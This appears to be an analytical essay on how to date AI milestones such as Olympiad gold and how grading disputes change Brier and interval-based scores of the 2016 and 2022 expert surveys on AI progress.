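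The method has Gemini write a solution, then review and improve it. The second step matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (small chunks of text) of reasoning per request, and it nearly always ran out on the first attempt. Next, the model acts as a strict examiner and lists errors and gaps, then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the examiner five times. If the examiner missed a given flaw one time in five, and its misses were independent, a flawed proof would pass all five checks about once in 3,000 attempts. But the same model probably misses the same flaw repeatedly, so the protection is weaker than that.

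Many people doubted the result at first. The person who ran Manifold's question about public models refused to count it, partly because Huang and Yang's first version had given the model hints. He promised to pay "yes" bettors twice their winnings if exactly the same prompting strategy got these models to gold, or near it, on the 2026 problems. Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* argued about whether a gold medal should count if the model was published before the contest but its instructions were written afterwards, and the one who argued hardest against counting it admitted to having a stake in the answer.

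A later test answers much of this objection. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a university-level contest. The problems were published after the code was released, so the prompts couldn't have contained the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd among 434 human participants. With the pipeline, it scored 94.5% and would have ranked third. This shows that the method brings out ability that ordinary prompting misses, though it doesn't prove that the Olympiad result was free of hindsight.

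If graders date the capability by the model alone, a system with roughly gold-level ability existed before the contest began, and the public could use it. If they count the model together with its instructions, the date can't be earlier than the day someone wrote those instructions. Graders who are dating when a lab could have built the system have good reason to choose the earlier date, because writing the prompts took far less than a year. Those who require a public achievement will keep the later date.

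Epoch AI would date the ability even earlier. It argued that models available in March 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, had much of what they needed to solve many problems of this kind, even though no model did well at first on that month's US olympiad. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker because nobody had got a gold-level performance out of o3-mini.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

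The possible dates also differ when a result comes from an unreleased model. OpenAI's gold-winning model was experimental, and the company said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Noam Brown, who worked on it, said that people at leading labs usually know what AI can do months before anyone else, although this result was new even to many of his colleagues. According to Axios, OpenAI tried the Olympiad problems after seeing the model do well on related tasks. So someone at OpenAI had reason to suspect the ability before the exam, but only the company's records could show how long before.

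Google's customers also had to wait for the system whose gold medal was reported in July, and those who subscribed in August got a weaker one. Epoch AI noted on 7 August that the version of Deep Think then available to the public was not the one that had won gold. It had given the public version an older Olympiad problem, rated 35, and the model failed all six attempts. Six weeks later, Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, still described the subscriber version as "lightweight".

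Secrecy matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing which model wrote it, how long it took or how many attempts failed. A correct proof lets outsiders confirm a first success, but it doesn't show whether the model would succeed on the next problem. For a milestone like phone banking, which requires reliable skill, one excellent transcript from a private system would be almost no evidence that the milestone had been reached.

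### Firsts that somebody takes back

Reports of a first are sometimes retracted. Before Google DeepMind published its silver-level result in 2024, an online publisher reported it too soon and then retracted the article. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called the article "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking", and outsiders could tell little more than that. The report turned out to be right, but a grader who had credited the result should still have gone back to "unknown" after the retraction, which removed evidence for the result without showing that the system had failed.

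Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in translation was never retracted, but academics who re-ran the comparison later that year narrowed it to isolated sentences. March 2018 is therefore still a reasonable date for translating isolated sentences of Chinese news, but anyone who had recorded it as the date for translating whole articles had to delete that entry.

### Recording a date as an interval

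Instead of choosing one day, a grader can record two. Let T be the unknown day on which AI first met the milestone, L the latest day on which it is known not to have done so, and U the earliest day by which there is confirmation that it had:

L < T ≤ U

For Olympiad gold, the interval depends on which achievement the grader has in mind.

| Achievement | Latest day known not achieved | Earliest day confirmed |
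|---|---|---|
| Gold score within the human time limit, with any credible markers | 25 July 2024 | 19 July 2025 |
| The same, with official IMO marks | 25 July 2024 | 21 July 2025 |
| A model exists that can reach gold with the right instructions | Uncertain | 10 July 2025, when the contest was due to begin, or earlier |

The first two intervals are almost a year long because the contest is annual. The lower end assumes that no other lab was secretly ahead of Google DeepMind in July 2024, which is likely but not certain. The midpoint, January 2025, is a poor estimate of T. A medal at the contest itself could not be won before July, and even the underlying skill probably came in the second half of the interval, given how badly public models did in March and how new OpenAI's methods were.

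The third row relies on Huang and Yang's result. Its upper end is the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the day they got their proofs, because the model's abilities had not changed in between. Its lower end is uncertain because a failed test may only show that the testers gave the model poor instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% on MathArena would have looked like proof that it was far from gold if Huang and Yang had not asked it to check its own work.

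The two kinds of reversal also change the interval differently. When the publisher withdrew the article about AlphaProof, U disappeared and L did not change. Google DeepMind's announcement on 25 July 2024 then supplied a new U. When professionals rejected Microsoft's translations of whole articles, U also disappeared, but L moved forward to the day of their test.

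## How disputed verdicts change a forecaster's score

Three published gradings of the 2016 list show how much a forecaster's score depends on who grades the milestones.

### Three gradings of one list

| Grading | Cut-off | Achieved | Experts' expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 January 2022 | 2 | 3.92 (95% interval 1 to 7) |
| Levermore | February 2023 | 10 (his own range 7 to 15) | About 9 |
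| Alexander, first table | 2023 | 11 | Not given |
| Alexander, second table | 2023 | 9 | Not given |

The gap between the expected totals of 3.92 and 9 is surprising, since both come from the same survey and refer to about the same day, five and a half years after it. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues pooled both question forms, and the fixed-years form tends to produce later dates. They may also have counted fewer milestones. Their survey shared 18 with the 2016 list, and adding poker makes 19. For those 19 alone, Levermore's table implies an expected total of about 5.6.

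The gradings differ on seven milestones:

| Milestone | Zhang and colleagues | Levermore | Alexander, first table | Alexander, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grouping unseen objects | No | Yes | 2021 | 2021 |
| Python code for quicksort | No | Yes | 2021 | 2021 |
| Video from a new angle | Not on their list | Yes | 2021 | No |
| Transcription | No | Yes | 2022 | No |
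| School essay | No | No | 2023 | 2023 |
| Explaining a game | No | Yes | 2022 | 2022 |

Some of these differences arise only because Zhang and colleagues stopped counting before the year Alexander gives for the achievement, as with transcription. But Alexander's first table lists four achievements by the end of 2021, and Zhang and colleagues counted only one of them, poker.

Alexander doesn't explain why video generation and transcription have dates in his first table and crosses in his second. Apart from those two, his list is Levermore's ten plus the essay. This overlap is weak confirmation because the two men had compared notes.

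### Rebuilding the Brier score

Levermore scored the median forecasts as of 5.5 years after the survey. Respondents had given only three dates per milestone, so he rounded down to the probability attached to the latest date that had passed. For example, if the 10% date had passed and the 50% date had not, he treated the forecast as 10%. He also used 10% for the four milestones whose 10% date was still in the future.

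| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Achieved | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his published score of 0.21. Six milestones contribute 4.86 of the 6.80: video generation, transcription, Python, explaining a game, and two kinds of question answering. The experts' score therefore depends mostly on how many 10% forecasts the grader decides came true.

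Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored 0.22 on his own AI forecasts and called that "slightly better than chance but not great". Brundage's description fits the 2016 experts better, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be achieved, and not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215.

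To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones and got a much worse score, 0.31. But he reports only one shuffle. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is better, at 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

### What one verdict is worth

Let p be the forecast for a milestone and N the number of milestones. Changing the verdict from "no" to "yes" replaces p² with (1 − p)² in the sum, so:

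change in score = [(1 − p)² − p²] / N = (1 − 2p) / N

For a 10% forecast on a list of 32, the change is 0.8/32, or 0.025. For a 50% forecast, it is zero.

When Alexander first compared notes with Levermore, seven verdicts were in dispute, counting the two sorting milestones that Stein-Perlman had questioned.

| Disputed milestone | Forecast | Levermore's final verdict | Effect of changing "no" to "yes" |
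|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10% | No | +0.025 |
| School essay | 10% | No | +0.025 |
| Transcription | 10% | Yes | +0.025 |
| Python code for quicksort | 10% | Yes | +0.025 |
| Explaining a game | 10% | Yes | +0.025 |
| StarCraft | 50% | No | 0 |
| Sorting very large lists | 50% | Yes | 0 |

If all seven verdicts are "no", the experts score 0.14, clearly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If all seven are "yes", they score 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Accepting Zhang and colleagues' verdict on Atari as well raises the 0.26 to 0.29. Strict grading improves the experts' score because they had given most of the milestones a low chance of arriving so soon.

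Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, first gave the experts a score of 0.19. He then changed the verdict on StarCraft to "no" and the verdict on explaining a game to "yes", which left the number of "yes" verdicts at ten but worsened the score to 0.21. The whole change came from explaining a game, for which he had little evidence. He and others had argued over the StarCraft verdict in more detail, but changing it did not affect the score.

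Under the same rounding rule, the experts score 0.24 using Alexander's first table and 0.19 using his second. Zhang and colleagues counted only Atari and poker as achieved by January 2022. The experts score 0.09 on that count, though this assumes a "no" for milestones that Zhang and colleagues may not have graded.

The verdicts also affect whether the experts seem to have expected progress too soon or too late. Levermore compared the real forecasts with two imaginary panels, one that expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long and one that expected it 1.5 times sooner. He reports that both did worse, at about 0.27 and 0.29. His stated rounding rule gives smaller gaps:

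| Verdicts on the seven disputed milestones | Dates 1.5 times later | Real forecasts | Dates 1.5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "no" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Levermore's | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| All "yes" | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

With his verdicts, the real forecasts still score best, but their lead over the slower panel is about as large as the effect of changing a single verdict. If all seven verdicts are "yes", the faster panel scores slightly better than the real one. A lenient grader could reasonably conclude that the experts had been too cautious, while a strict grader would find little difference between their forecasts and slower ones.

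### Rounding and interpolation

The rounding is harshest on forecasts whose next date was just about to arrive. The experts gave phone banking a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six. At 5.5 years, the 50% date was only six months away, but Levermore's rule still treats the forecast as 10%. A straight line between the two dates gives:

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 43%

He marked phone banking "not achieved", so rounding cut its squared difference from 0.19 to 0.01. For Angry Birds, rounding turned a forecast of 80% into 50% and cut the squared difference from 0.64 to 0.25. In both cases, rounding lowered the probability the experts had given to something that didn't happen.

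Rounding the experts' forecasts barely changes their overall score. Interpolating all 32 forecasts instead, with a line from zero on the day of the survey to the 10% date, gives 0.216 rather than 0.2125. Levermore thought that rounding unfairly penalised the experts. It does for the milestones he marked as achieved, where a higher forecast would have scored better, but it helps them about as much on the others.

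Rounding has a bigger effect on the expected total. The rounded forecasts add up to 6.8 achievements, while the interpolated ones add up to 9.2, close to the total of about nine that Levermore estimated by eye. Anyone who compared 6.8 with the ten he counted would think the experts had underestimated progress by a third.

Interpolation also makes the score less sensitive to disputed verdicts, because it moves several forecasts closer to 50%, where the verdict affects the score less. The essay forecast, for example, rises from 10% to 38%. The score then stays between 0.15 and 0.24 however the seven disputes are resolved, so the experts always do better than if they had said 50% every time. If the Atari dispute is included, the score can reach 0.26, which is worse than always saying 50%.

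Rounding makes the choice of scoring date matter too. If Levermore had scored the forecasts six months later with the same verdicts, the forecast for phone banking would have risen to 50% and the one for Angry Birds to 90%. The experts' score would have increased from 0.21 to 0.24, as much as if he had changed his verdict on the essay.

### Near misses

Interpolation smooths the forecast, but the outcome still jumps from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event will probably happen by 7 July 2020. If it happens on 14 July, the forecaster gets a bad score for what most people would call a good forecast.

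They recommend fitting a continuous distribution, which gives a probability for every date. This is necessary but not sufficient, because someone who reads the distribution only at 7 July will still count the forecast as a miss. The scoring rule also has to use the other dates.

One rule that does is the continuous ranked probability score. Metaculus used it in a review of its AI forecasts, which covered 88 questions with numerical or date answers alongside 64 yes-or-no questions. If F(t) is the forecast probability that a milestone will be achieved by time t, and T is when it is achieved, the score is:

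score = ∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ₜ₌ᵀ^∞ (1 − F(t))² dt

This adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The first part penalises a forecaster for expecting the milestone before it came, and the second for still doubting it afterwards. A lower score is again better, and the score is in years unless the scorer divides by the length of the period.

A dispute about the date then has a limited effect. Moving T later by a short time changes the score by (2F(T) − 1) times the delay. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of success by T, a week's delay improves the score by 0.8 weeks. If the forecaster gave about a 50% chance, the delay hardly changes the score.

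Levermore's table gives a 46% chance that AI would write a good enough school essay within 6.5 years of the survey, and a 52.5% chance within 7.5 years. Graders might disagree about whether AI first did this in early 2023 or early 2024. That disagreement would change the date-based score by about three days, but under the rounded Brier score for a single deadline it would change the squared difference from 0.01 to 0.81.

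This rule also works for a date recorded as an interval, because a scorer can calculate the result at both ends. It doesn't help with near misses in skill, such as AlphaStar's at StarCraft, where the grader still has to decide whether T has arrived.

### Milestones still open when scoring stops

The second half of the date-based score can't be calculated for a milestone that nobody has achieved. A scorer who stops at time S can calculate only the penalty for having expected the milestone by then, ∫₀ˢ F(t)² dt. Leaving out open milestones would be worse, because milestones with known dates are disproportionately early ones.

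Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years. Levermore judged that six of these had been achieved by February 2023 and nine had not. A scorer who looked only at the six would find that the experts' forecasts were too late every time. Across all fifteen, interpolation predicts two or three achievements by that date, compared with the actual six, so the forecasts still look somewhat late, but much less so.

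Alexander's count for the 2016 panel partly avoids this problem because it includes milestones that were still open after their 50% year among the forecasts that were too early. He could not yet tell whether a forecast of 2026 was too early, though he could already find that it was too late. He reports that the experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, but his table seems to show at least seven forecasts that were too early. AI had not managed phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry or the 20-minute Atari task by their 50% years, and it achieved sorting and factoid questions a year late.

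People who score their own forecasts early face the same asymmetry. A prediction that something won't happen this year can fail in July, but nobody can confirm it until December, so early scoring tends to make a forecaster look too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* scores ten predictions for 2026 five months before the year's end. The author had decided that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had already failed, but on a closer look she found this more ambiguous than she had assumed.

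The ten-year deadline for the 2016 list has now passed. After rounding, 19 of the 32 forecasts for mid-2026 are 50%, and a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the milestone was met. The 19 include translation, transcription, Python, the essay and explaining a game, so disputes over those five no longer affect the score.

Nine other forecasts have reached 90%, including five that Levermore marked "not achieved" in 2023: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and the 20-minute Atari task. Changing one of these five verdicts to "yes" now improves the experts' score by 0.025, and changing all five improves it by 0.125. Strict grading therefore hurts the experts on these five in 2026, although it helped them on most of the disputed milestones in 2023.

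### Why the 2016 panel looked good and the 2022 panel looked bad

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 experts. By his count, their errors were evenly balanced, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. He then checked the 2022 panel's forecasts for nearly the same achievements and found that nine had come earlier than expected and none on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the intervals.

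The nine-to-zero result is weaker evidence against the panel than it sounds, because the count was made in 2023 and the earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. Any milestone reached by the time of the count had to be early, even if the panel was perfectly calibrated.

The eight surprises are better evidence of a real failure. If the panel's probabilities had been right, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived before their 10% dates, and fewer within a few months. Some of the eight had happened before the survey, but that doesn't excuse the panel's median waiting times of four to ten years for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT soon afterwards.

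The five are probably sorting large lists, explaining a game and three kinds of question answering, because the waiting times he lists match those entries in his table. The first two are disputed milestones themselves. Levermore's evidence for sorting was a specialised algorithm unrelated to ChatGPT. Even without those two, the panel expected to wait at least four years for each of the other three.

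Alexander suspects that experts mostly choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, the joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Similarly, an expert may say "six years" for any task that sounds moderately hard, whatever the current year. If the task was done in 2023, an expert who said this in 2016 would look prescient and one who said it in 2022 would look foolish, though neither knew more than the other.

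To test this, he measured how far each 50% date had moved between the two surveys. The movement would have been zero if experts had stuck to their dates, and six years if they had always given the same waiting time. The median was three years, but the mean was only about one because the dates for theorem proving, the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller moved 29, 24 and 14 years closer. This supports his explanation only in part. A panel that always gave the same waiting time wouldn't have made those three changes, and some dates should have moved later because AI had failed to meet them.

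Some of the 2022 panel's changes may also have been right. It moved the date for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, which looks like a much better forecast now that AI has reached gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Neither the StarCraft nor the Angry Birds milestone had been reached by 2023, so the 2022 dates for both are certain to be closer than the 2016 dates, whenever success comes. The 2016 panel was closer on eight of the nine milestones in Alexander's second table, all but Python. The comparison in early 2023 therefore covered the milestones that most favoured the 2016 panel.

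Brier scores also make the gap between the panels look smaller. With the nine achievements in the second table, the 2016 panel scores 0.19. The 2022 panel would have scored 0.235 if it had given every milestone a 10% chance by early 2023, or 0.26 if it had given each a 5% chance. These figures are only illustrative, but the gap they show is about as large as the effect of changing two or three verdicts.

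*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 2022 panel's forecasts for the essay and for factual questions as evidence that experts underestimate AI. It doesn't mention that the 2016 panel's median for the essay was 2023. Its evidence from benchmarks is better, because nobody has to judge whether a milestone was met. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, which was far too low. Forecasts were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did even worse than the other forecasters. This makes it more likely that researchers in 2022 did underestimate AI, even if Alexander's count exaggerates by how much.

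### What 32 related milestones can show

Even if everyone accepted Levermore's verdicts, 32 milestones would be too few to measure the experts' skill precisely. The squared differences in his calculation range from 0.01 to 0.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. If the milestones were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.30/√32, or about 0.05. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.11 to 0.32, which is wider than the range produced by the seven disputes.

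The milestones aren't independent, either. Alexander's judges credited five to a single product, and progress on robot hands would help with both laundry and Lego. If the outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, the list is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent milestones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between milestones, 32 milestones give about as much information as eight independent ones. The standard error then doubles to about 0.11, and the experts' score is consistent with anything from excellent forecasting to doing much worse than someone who always says 50%.

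The forecasts contain little information about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. For the 2022 panel, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. In 2016, the median answer was ten years for nearly half the milestones, including six of the ten that Levermore counted as achieved. The experts gave the same date for writing Python code and assembling any Lego set, but AI soon managed only the first.

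The accurate total is also less impressive when broken down by subject. Interpolating from Levermore's table suggests that the experts expected AI to achieve about four of the ten milestones in game playing and robotics by the cut-off, but it achieved only one, poker. They expected fewer than two of the six that involve writing code, answering questions, writing an essay or explaining a game, and AI achieved five. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall forecast of about nine came close to the ten achievements he counted. The accurate total was therefore a poor reason to trust the panel's forecasts about robots or chatbots.
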